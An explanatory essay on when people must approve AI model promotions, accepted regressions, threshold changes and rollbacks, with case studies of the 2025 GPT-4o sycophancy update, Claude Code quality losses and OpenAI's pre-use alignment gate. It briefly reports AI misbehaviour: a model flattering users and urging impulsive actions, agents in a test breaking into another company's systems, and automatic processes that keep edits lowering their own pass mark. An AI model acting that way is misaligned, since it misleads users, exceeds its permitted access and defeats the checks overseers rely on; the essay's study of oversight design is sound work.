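# Human approval for AI actions: who may promote a model version or accept a loss of quality

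## Gates, regressions and approvals: what is being decided

Organisations that run software built on AI models change it often. They retrain the model, rewrite its instructions, connect it to new tools or switch to a newer model from a supplier. Each time, someone or something must decide whether the new version replaces the old one. A person may decide after reading test results, or a program may compare the two versions' scores and install the one that scores higher. An engineer may propose the change, or an AI system may propose it after rewriting part of itself or of other software.

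A human-authorised decision takes effect only after a named person with the authority to refuse it has approved it. Emailing someone about a change that is already live does not count as approval. People disagree about which decisions should require approval, because every approval takes somebody's time and many changes are trivial.

### One change, from proposal to rollback

Suppose an online shop uses an AI model to answer its customers. Version 7 is in use and is the baseline, the accepted version against which the shop compares new versions. An engineer trains version 8 on another year of conversations and proposes it as a replacement, which makes it a candidate. The team runs both versions on the same 10,000 past questions, for which staff have worked out the right answers. A thousand of these are refund requests, where an error means paying money the shop did not owe or turning away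 a customer with a valid claim.

| Test result | Version 7 (baseline) | Version 8 (candidate) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all 10,000 questions | 8,200 | 8,700 |
| Errors in the 1,000 refund requests | 20 | 50 |
| Errors in the other 9,000 questions | 1,780 | 1,250 |

Version 8 raises the share of correct answers from 82% to 87%, but it also raises the refund error rate from 2% to 5%. Those thirty extra errors in a thousand cases are unlikely to be due to chance, and anyone who read only the top line of the table would miss them. This loss is a regression, meaning that the candidate does worse at something the baseline did well. The term is unrelated to regression in statistics, which is a method of fitting a line or curve to data.

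The test results alone don't show whether version 8 is better. Version 8 makes 530 fewer ordinary errors and 30 more refund errors, so it is better only if a refund error costs the shop less than 530/30, or about 18, times as much as an ordinary one. If a wrong answer about delivery times costs a pound of staff time and a wrong refund costs forty pounds, version 8 loses money. Somebody has to supply that ratio, and a program that installs whichever version has the higher overall score in effect treats the two kinds of error as equally costly.

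Promotion is the step that makes version 8 the version in use. The gate, a check that a change must pass before it takes effect, comes between the test and promotion. It applies an acceptance rule, which is the exact condition, including any thresholds, that a candidate must meet to pass. If the rule requires only at least as many correct answers as the baseline, version 8 passes. If it also requires that the refund error rate rise by no more than one percentage point, version 8 fails, because the rate rose by three. That one-point limit is the margin, the largest loss of quality the rule allows.

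Suppose the shop has the stricter rule. The head of customer service reads the results and decides that, with a holiday backlog building up, the extra correct answers are worth the refund errors for six weeks. She signs a waiver, a recorded decision by an authorised person to let a change through although it failed a check, and version 8 goes live. Ten days later, complaints about refunds pile up and the shop returns to version 7. This is a rollback, a return to a previously accepted version. It does not recover the money paid out under version 8.

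These steps are easy to confuse, particularly when software carries out all of them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that update their own memory, tools or instructions, separates them in a formal model. One mechanism proposes a set of possible updates. A selection policy then picks one or none of them using two inputs: a utility score û(δ), which rates how useful a candidate δ is, and an authorisation condition c(δ), which represents the safety and permission evidence the system requires before it commits an update. A last step commits the update, revises it, ignores it or quarantines it. For the shop, û is the 87% and c is the refund limit together with any signature the shop requires. In this model, a good score is evidence that an update is useful, but it doesn't give permission to use the update more widely. Chen and colleagues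 also caution that a candidate that satisfies c complies only with the controls in force at that moment, which may leave out something users need, just as version 8 would have passed if nobody at the shop had thought to write a refund limit.

### What a gate can do when quality falls

A gate that detects a regression can flag it, meaning it records the problem or warns of it but lets the change go ahead. At the shop, version 8 would go live overnight, and the log would contain a line about refund errors. That line would protect customers only if someone with the power to act read it soon.

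The gate can instead block the change until an authorised person grants a waiver. The measurement and warning are the same, but inaction now stops the change instead of allowing it. For example, version 7 stays in use if the head of customer service is away.

The strictest setting refuses the version and allows no waiver. The team must then repair version 8 or change the rule. Almost any real system lets someone change the rule, because someone has to maintain it, so a gate without waivers is only as strict as the control over its settings.

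*AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, from the cloud company Amazon Web Services, recommends running automated tests before any human approval, so that reviewers spend no time on changes that fail. Reviewers then approve candidates that have already passed, and the guidance describes no waiver for one that has failed. The head of customer service could instead excuse a failure. An organisation can give these two powers to different people, or use only one of them.

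### Approval before an action, supervision during it, review after it

"Human in the loop" can refer to approval, supervision or review, which differ greatly in what a person can still prevent. Approval comes before an action, and nothing happens without it. For example, a manager at the shop must confirm every refund above £200. Supervision takes place during an action, as when a team leader watches live conversations. The team leader can take one over, but this doesn't undo what has already happened. Review comes afterwards, when a person can find errors, repair some of them and change the rules for next time. An accountant does this by reading a sample of last week's refunds on Monday morning.

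Software can enforce approval by pausing a task until someone approves or rejects it. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, documentation for developers who build AI agents on its network, describes a function that can wait for months for that decision. The sample code records who approved.

Unanswered approval requests are an awkward case. In one Cloudflare example, a request expires after seven days, the workflow stops with an error, and the matter goes to a manager. AWS also suggests a backup approver for higher-risk changes, but allows automatic approval of low-risk ones when the time runs out. Automatic approval may be sensible for a change of wording, but because no person made the decision, it is not human-authorised, even if the log labels it that way.

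### The decisions at issue

Promoting a model version is the most visible decision that an organisation might reserve for people. AWS sorts changes to agents into three risk tiers. Every model change falls in the highest tier, which calls for automated tests and approval by several people, including a technical lead and a business owner. A small rewording of the agent's instructions falls in the lowest tier and needs only the automated tests.

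Accepting a measured regression is a separate decision from promoting a version, even when both are made at the same meeting. Promoting a candidate with no known losses requires trusting the test, whereas promoting version 8 means judging that its improvements elsewhere justify 30 more refund errors in every thousand requests. Those errors affect different customers from the ones who get the better answers.

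A team can also avoid the waiver by changing the threshold or the test set. If the shop widens the margin from one point to three, version 8 passes with no exception on record. Dropping the hardest refund cases from the test could have the same effect and would be harder to notice. Changing the threshold is a larger concession than the waiver, though it looks more technical, because it applies to every later candidate, while the waiver covered one candidate for six weeks.

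Widening an agent's permissions can make its errors more costly without lowering its measured quality. Suppose version 7 can pay refunds of up to £50 on its own, and the shop raises the limit to £500. If the error rate stays at 2%, a gate that checks only for regressions would pass the change, even though each error can now cost ten times as much. AWS puts increases in autonomy, new categories of tools and changes to guardrails (the limits on what an agent may do) in its highest tier, but it counts connecting one more tool as medium risk, which needs only a colleague's review.

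Once the shop deletes the old version, version 7, it has no rollback. It must then repair a bad promotion while customers wait, instead of reversing it within minutes. AWS tells teams to test their rollback procedures every quarter, but its tiers do not mention deletion. They also do not mention changes to thresholds or test sets, though a team could count those as guardrail changes.

### Why the question is pressing now

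AI companies have begun to hand much of the work of building AI to their own models, and in September 2026 two of them published figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. According to Mint's news account of the post, *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. The rating uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work is at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large portions under close human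 direction.

Anthropic reports no work at AL5, the level at which a system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. Deployment is promotion, so at AL5 no person approves promotion. At the level below, "a human supervises" could mean that someone must sign off before anything takes effect or that someone glances at the results later. The 26% therefore doesn't measure how many decisions a human authorised.

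Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and that the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions from that month. An online monitor checks every action before it runs, usually within seconds, and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in the month. A second system examines transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 a week reach a person. At such volumes the check before each action has to be automatic. People can authorise only a small share of decisions, and the practical problem is choosing which ones.

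In *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company says people still choose the research aims and which findings to follow up, and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Some of the usage data fit that description. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and over the previous six months more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but as Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, this measures how long the agents ran, not how much work a person would have done in that time.

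The list only describes practice. It doesn't specify an approver or an acceptance rule, and it doesn't cover the smaller choices within a deployment decision. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, found that in a typical session people make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. Setting a threshold in a test file can easily be mistaken for a decision about how to do the work.

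Both companies were measuring themselves. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic concedes that no standard method exists and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risks. On 5 November 2026 METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an 11-week study of Anthropic's internal data. Scores for the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

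This broadly supports Anthropic's description of its own work, with two reservations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers must take much of the assessment on trust. METR also compared the company's August risk report with non-public data and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR was studying speed rather than who signs off on a promotion, and its assessment does not cover OpenAI.

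Approvers also come under pressure when the work they review is produced faster. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The obvious way to go faster is then to hand part of the review to an automatic check.

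## Why some decisions are kept for people, and the objections

A team can automate the work of review and still leave the decision to a person. For example, a program can put all 10,000 questions to version 8 and list its errors, and a person can then decide whether those errors are acceptable. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) studied what people want AI agents to do in everyday life and at work. Its participants similarly judged how much work an AI should do separately from who should have authority over consequential decisions. Their preference doesn't justify keeping decisions for people, but five arguments might. These arguments differ in strength and in the decisions they cover.

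### How much loss is acceptable

As with the refund errors, a test can count a candidate's failures but can't settle how much they matter or who ought to bear them. Every acceptance rule depends on an answer to both questions, so someone has to make a value judgement before a gate can accept anything, however much testing is done.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which concerns tests where people attack a model to find its failures, shows where the judgement enters the mathematics. Let L be the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let O₀ be the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. To minimise expected cost, a company should deploy only if the odds after testing are at most 1/L. A test that finds no failure multiplies the earlier odds by a factor below one. For deployment, that factor must be no larger than

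τ = 1 / (L × O₀).

Suppose an unsafe release would be a hundred times as bad as a delay and the odds start even, so L = 100 and O₀ = 1. Then τ is 0.01, and a clean result has to cut the odds that the model is unsafe to a hundredth of their starting value. If the harm occurs at a rate of one in 100, this takes at least 915 trials. It takes 9,204 at a rate of one in 1,000, and 92,097 at one in 10,000. The required evidence can be calculated from L, but L can't be calculated from the test data. A company losing customers to a rival and a patient whose treatment depends on the model could choose very different values of L without either making an arithmetic error.

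Setting L also hides several choices in one number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which draws on risk limits in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries, identifies three: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how to handle uncertainty about all of this. A single ratio also leaves out who gets hurt. Thirty wrong refunds cost the shop the same whether they affect customers at random or only those who write poor English.

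Values matter even before anyone deploys a model. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a contest to predict people's life outcomes, in which the models scored poorly. Wrongly concluding that lives are hard to predict could make public policy less effective, and the opposite mistake could misdirect public money. How much evidence to demand for either conclusion depends on which mistake seems worse, a problem philosophers call inductive risk.

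The obvious objection is that a person can make the judgement once. When the head of customer service has decided how many ordinary errors a refund error is worth, a program can apply her ratio to every candidate, probably more consistently than she would. This is correct, so people need to choose the rule but don't need to apply it each time. They need to decide individual cases only when the rule isn't enough, such as when a candidate fails and the team wants a waiver, or when a loss appears that nobody thought to include in the rule.

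### Someone who can answer for the result

When a change harms people, somebody should be able to explain it, answer for it and put it right. A person can fairly answer only for something they understood and could have stopped. So a change that could cause harm seems to need a person who understands it and can refuse it before it takes effect.

Philosophers developed this argument most fully for weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) wanted to prevent a "responsibility gap", in which a machine does harm and no human is fairly to blame. They set two conditions for human control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. An image classifier that got good results by using the snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies would have failed this condition. The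 tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

Having a person "in the loop" isn't enough to meet these conditions, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the process without controlling it. But people can exercise control in advance. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of an earlier choice to drink, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a commander could control a weapon through decisions made well before an attack. By the same reasoning, a person who approves version 7 with a proper understanding of it can be responsible for thousands of later conversations that nobody watches.

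But the same person has to have both the understanding and the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The shop would have the same problem if the engineer knew about the refund errors and the manager signed after seeing only the 87%.

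A signature can also put blame on someone who had little control. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator nearest to an automated system, who can absorb the blame when it fails, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level. Operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water. Early headlines blamed human error. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, attention soon turned to the safety driver, although Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian and the car's automatic braking was off.

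The human operator doesn't always get the blame. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians couldn't see the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. Still, the objection has force against approval rules. If an approver has ten minutes, a one-page summary and a boss who expects a yes, the rule provides someone to blame without giving people control over the decision.

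Answerability does not always require prior approval. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, some forms of legal liability need only a causal link, whereas criminal responsibility usually needs knowledge and intention. A shop can compensate customers for wrong refunds whether or not anyone approved the version that caused them, so prior approval matters most where compensation would be a poor remedy. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes a framework in which delegating a task also transfers responsibility and accountability for it, even when both parties are AI systems. But a customer can't collect damages from a program, so a person or company must still be liable for what it does.

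### Who sets the pass mark

A pass mark is useful only if it is harder for a bad candidate to reach than for a good one. Anyone who can lower the mark can make any candidate pass, and anyone who gains from a pass has a reason to lower it, so whoever gains shouldn't set the mark. This applies to software even if it doesn't want anything. An automatic process that tries many edits and keeps those that lead to a pass will tend to keep an edit that lowers the mark, if one is possible.

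A formal result supports part of this. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that, if a person and an agent face the same range of problems, the person should delegate every decision only if their values match almost perfectly. The proof assumes ideally rational parties and isn't about pass marks. But whoever controls the pass mark nearly controls every later acceptance, so giving software that control is a very broad delegation. Letting software choose among candidates under a fixed mark is much narrower, and the theorem doesn't rule it out.

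People have conflicts of interest too. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date should not set the pass mark for a candidate model, and neither should the model itself. So this argument supports separating the roles rather than requiring a person, and in principle a second automatic system with no stake in the outcome could set the mark. Somebody would then have to set a pass mark for the second system. Eventually a person has to accept one of these marks, because each contains a judgement about how much loss of quality is acceptable.

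### Changes that nobody can undo

Trial and error works when errors are easy to reverse. Some changes can't be reversed, and others pass their faults on to later versions, so these need a check beforehand. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), a study of when people hand tasks to an AI agent and when they do them themselves, contrasts reading data, which has small consequences, with deletion, which is destructive and hard to undo. For the shop, deleting version 7 clearly needs a check first. So does sending a customer's address to a stranger, because no rollback will retrieve it.

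Later versions can inherit a fault in two ways. If the shop trains version 9 on conversations that version 8 conducted, version 9 may learn the wrong refunds as correct answers, and restoring version 7 won't remove them from the data. Small permitted losses can also add up. If each version may raise the refund error rate by one percentage point over its predecessor, the rate can go from 2% to 7% in five promotions without a failed check. The shop can prevent this by measuring every candidate against the last version that a person accepted.

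None of this shows that the check must be human, since an automatic gate also acts before the change. Often it is better to make the change reversible by keeping the old version for a month, storing a copy of the training data and holding large payments for a day. These precautions may cost less than an approver's time. But some changes stay irreversible whatever the team does, and for those somebody has to accept the risk of a permanent loss.

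### One mistake, repeated

Ten employees tend to make different mistakes, which a colleague may notice, but software repeats the same faulty decision wherever it runs. The decision to install a version therefore deserves more scrutiny than any single action the version takes. If version 8 handled a million refund requests, its extra 3% of errors would come to 30,000.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that risks to people rise as users cede control, partly because an early error in a multi-step task can lead to others. They would rule out systems that write and run their own code beyond set limits, and they prefer partly autonomous systems that keep some human control. Their evidence is a review of research, product descriptions and news, sorted by ethical value. It identifies ways risk can grow but does not measure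 how much. They also find that some benefits grow with autonomy. They acknowledge the opposing view that powerful AI could offset human error, but reply that people should keep some control even then.

A human decision can spread as widely as an automatic one. If an approver carelessly signs off on version 8, every customer gets it. The shop can also limit the spread without an approver by sending the new version only 1% of requests at first. In the example, that means 300 extra errors before a decision to continue, instead of 30,000.

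Scale therefore calls for gradual release and an independent check. Whether a person can provide that check depends on what they can see, and an approver who sees only the score that the gate has already used can add little. Mitchell and colleagues describe a Cold War false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people found the error by comparing separate warning systems. At Three Mile Island, the operators had a misleading indicator, and their intervention made the accident worse.

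### What approvers can do, and what they cost

The classic objection to human oversight of automation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses industrial plants where machines did the work and people watched. Even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators' skills also fade from disuse, so they are out of practice when something goes wrong and they have to take over.

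Bainbridge's deeper point is that when a computer decides faster than people and weighs more factors, the operator can't verify its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether they look acceptable. If the plant installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, even judging that is "an impossible task". Checking can also make results worse. In an experiment by Ephrath that she cites, performance fell with computer help because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

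Laws that require human oversight of algorithms have a similar problem. Green (2021) examined 41 such policies for government and concluded that people can't provide the required oversight, so the policies legitimize faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability. Workload is part of the explanation. Discussing Gmail's automated spam protection, Green said that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule (*Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025, a notice from his school, the University of Michigan's Ford School).

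These objections are strongest against oversight in which people watch a process or check a stream of outputs. But a promotion can wait while the approver reads the results, asks for another test and talks to the people who handle refunds. Green's remedy is itself a form of prior approval. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that any human oversight works, and the public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt it. So a critic of routine oversight can consistently support a few well-prepared approvals. Later sections report how people perform when approval requests are frequent.

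Bainbridge's objection still partly applies. The head of customer service can't recheck 10,000 answers, so she relies on a summary to judge the trade-off. If approvals become rare, she may also lose touch with the work. Bainbridge suggests simulators for operators who seldom take control, and says the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. An approver could practise on old candidates whose faults the team already knows.

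Delay also costs money. Suppose the shop answers 10,000 questions a week, in the same proportions as its test, and an ordinary error costs £1 and a refund error £40. Version 8 would then lose the shop £670 a week. A good candidate, with the same improvement on ordinary questions but no extra refund errors, would save £530 a week, which the shop forgoes for each week it waits. If a bad version would run for four weeks before anyone noticed, a week-long review pays for itself only when more than about one candidate in six is bad. For a one-day review, the threshold falls to about one in 36. The calculation ignores the approver's wages and assumes that she catches every bad version, but it shows how much the value of a review depends on its speed. Automatic tests that prepare the evidence in advance make human approval worthwhile for more kinds of change.

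### A test for reserving decisions

The arguments lead to three questions about a proposed change:

1. Would it impose a loss, or the risk of a larger loss, that no rule approved by a person already allows?
2. Would it alter the rule, tests or permissions that govern later changes?
3. Could it do serious harm, counting every place where it takes effect, before anyone could undo it?

If any answer is yes, a person should authorise the change before it takes effect; otherwise, software can decide. Because that person must be answerable for the decision, they should understand the possible loss, have the time and authority to refuse, and not gain if the change is approved.

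| Decision | Reason | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Run the checks | Changes nothing in use | Software |
| Refuse a candidate that fails | Keeps the accepted version in use | Software |
| Roll back to an accepted version | Restores something a person accepted | Software, which then notifies a person |
| Promote a minor rewording that passes every check | Adds no unapproved loss and is quick to undo | Software, under a rule that a person approved |
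| Promote a new model version | Untested behaviour could reach every user | A person |
| Accept a regression beyond the margin | Imposes a loss that the rule forbids | A person |
| Loosen a threshold or remove test cases | Changes the standard for every later candidate | A person who doesn't gain by a pass |
| Widen an agent's permissions | Makes each error potentially more costly | A person |
| Delete the only version available for rollback | Removes the way back | A person |

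The entry for new model versions is the most debatable. A new model can behave differently in situations that no test covers, so passing every test doesn't settle the third question. But if the model only recommends films, reaches 1% of users at first and can be withdrawn within minutes, the answer may be no, in which case software could promote it.

The test also has to depend on what a change does, whatever the team calls it. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, complain that developers bury decisions about an AI system's authority in prompts, tool definitions and runtime settings. They propose writing these decisions down as requirements, with graduated levels of authority. At the shop, the £50 refund limit might be one sentence in the agent's instructions. Somebody could then raise it to £500 in what looks like a minor rewording, and the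 change would go through without human review.

### Why refusing and accepting differ

Software may refuse a candidate but not accept a regression, even though it can be wrong in both cases, because the two decisions affect users differently. An automatic refusal leaves users with version 7, whose known faults somebody has examined and accepted, while an automatic acceptance gives them a new version with a loss that nobody has agreed to. Wrong refusals are also easier to discover. The engineer whose candidate failed has good reason to investigate, but a customer who is wrongly denied a refund may never learn that the shop changed anything.

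The older version has priority only because a person accepted it, not because it is better. Version 8 answers more questions correctly, and the shop loses an improvement with every wrong refusal. If software promoted versions 5, 6 and 7 without anyone's approval, refusing version 8 keeps the shop on a version that nobody chose.

Bainbridge makes a similar distinction for industrial plants. She recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so someone or something has to stabilise it. Keeping the current version is usually like the simple shutdown, but not when the current version is itself harmful.

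Suppose the shop discovers that version 7 reveals customers' addresses to anyone who phrases a request in a certain way. Version 8 fixes the leak but fails the refund limit. Automatically refusing version 8 would prolong the leak, and automatically rolling back from it would bring the leak back. The earlier acceptance no longer counts, because the person who gave it didn't know about the leak. A change in the law or in the shop's refund policy could also invalidate an acceptance.

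The shop needs a way to withdraw its acceptance of version 7, so that software stops treating that version as safe to return to. The gate can still block version 8, but it should call an approver at once instead of only logging the block. Besides choosing between the two versions, she could sign a short waiver for version 8 and send all refund requests to staff until the engineers repair it.

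## Release decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 and 2026

The head of customer service knew about the refund errors when she signed the waiver for version 8. Approvers at AI companies don't always know about a model's faults when they approve it. In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update with a serious fault that none of its release tests measured. In March 2026 Anthropic knowingly accepted a small loss of quality in return for speed, and reversed the decision five weeks later. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped a planned release because the model fell short in tests of its behaviour. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies.

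### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, a model that people used through its chat service, ChatGPT. The new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users and, more seriously, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

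The likely cause was the model's training. OpenAI has the model write responses, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. Changes to memory and fresher data may also have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

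OpenAI tested the combined version in four ways before launch. Offline evaluations used fixed sets of questions to measure its mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Expert staff talked to it in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations mostly covered the direct harm a malicious user might do with the model's help and the model's answers on topics such as suicide. An A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of people on the old one.

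Of these, OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as able to block a launch. It also had tests for hallucination (confidently stating things that are false) and deception, but used them more to track overall progress than to stop a launch. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

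The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few colleagues' impressions, despite the good results. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

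The favourable A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because training had just begun to reward the model for thumbs-ups, which the A/B test also counted as one measure of success. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the test. Only the expert testers were likely to notice that users were pleased for a bad reason, and they could not block the release.

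So people accepted this regression because no blocking check measured sycophancy. They didn't weigh it against the update's benefits, since nobody had measured it for them or even named it. If the update had failed a sycophancy test, someone would have had to excuse a specific fault, which is harder than overruling a colleague who has a bad feeling about the tone.

The rollback was fast for a service that size, but it still took days. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched early usage and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began a full return to the previous version, which took about another 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid new faults. Most users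 therefore had the sycophantic version for about four days, and the rollback couldn't undo any impulsive decisions they had made on that version's advice.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems, as reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, to explicitly approve model behaviour for each launch, and in some cases to let volunteers try a version first. The company had not announced the April update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle, but it now said that no launch is small.

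These promises address the obvious objection to blocking tests, that nobody can write one for every fault in advance. If testers' impressions can stop a launch, a fault that nobody foresaw can stop one too. But OpenAI did not say how strong an impression has to be or how many testers have to share it, so the person who decides could still find that "slightly off" isn't enough.

### A loss that Anthropic accepted for speed

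Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a setting called effort, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers or acts. More reasoning generally produces better work, but it takes longer and uses more of the user's allowance. When Anthropic added its model Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February 2026, it set the default effort to high. Some users found that the model reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen.

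On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort level from high to medium. It knew from internal tests that medium effort produced "slightly lower intelligence" with much shorter delays on most tasks, according to its April 2026 post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The company explained the change to users in a notice inside the program. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April. It now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff".

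This was a real regression, and people accepted it deliberately. Anthropic had correctly predicted from its tests that quality would fall, but misjudged whether customers would accept worse code in exchange for shorter waits. Customers who complained said they would rather have the more intelligent setting by default and choose lower effort for simple tasks. Anthropic did not publish the size of the loss, the time saved or the number of complaints, so outsiders can't tell how bad the misjudgement was.

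Any user could have switched back to high effort on the first day. Anthropic added reminders at startup and a more visible control, but most users stayed on medium. They may have been satisfied with it or never thought about the setting. In either case, whoever set the default determined the effort level for most users. The model itself had not changed, so a company that requires approval only for new model versions would not have required it for this change.

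Two other changes reduced the quality of Claude Code in the same weeks, and Anthropic did not know about either loss when it released the changes.

| Change | In effect, 2026 | What Anthropic knew before release |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed a slight loss of quality |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Reviews and tests had missed a bug |
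| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | Tests showed no loss |

Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning for later reference. The change of 26 March was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program clear it again at every later turn, so Claude continued with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed several human and software reviews, several kinds of automatic test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The company then needed more than a week to find the cause, partly because of an unrelated internal experiment and a separate display change that hid the bug in most sessions.

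As part of the investigation, Anthropic had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. The result is mildly encouraging for automatic review, but it covers a single bug that the company already knew was there.

The instruction of 16 April limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and seen no regression in the evaluations it had chosen. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines of the system prompt to see the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A gate that used the original tests and blocked every regression would still have passed the change in April.

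User complaints exposed all three problems, but slowly. Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline, and at first Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation. OpenAI needed only a weekend to recognise its problem in April 2025, because one faulty version had reached everybody almost at once. Gradual release can therefore make a fault harder to trace when several changes are spreading at the same time.

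Anthropic has since said that it will run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. A change that might reduce intelligence will also go through a "soak period" of limited use before wider release, and then reach users gradually. These measures should reveal more losses before they affect most users. But the company did not say how large a loss would stop a change, and the tests had already found the loss when it made the mistaken decision of 4 March.

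### GPT-6 Astra and the check before internal use

OpenAI's 2025 promise concerned public launches. By the summer of 2026, its models could do damage before launch because staff were using them as agents that ran programs and worked for long periods without supervision. In July, OpenAI said it had paused internal use of one long-running model after a series of incidents and built new evaluations from the failures it observed. The same month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

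For GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, OpenAI introduced what its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Alignment here means that a model does what people intend and stays within the limits they set. Staff don't get access to a model that fails, so this evaluation comes well before the public release.

After an Astra model passes, staff use it under restrictions before it becomes more widely available inside the company as a coding agent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Software also monitors every Astra model that uses tools and alerts people who can stop its work. OpenAI paused any internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

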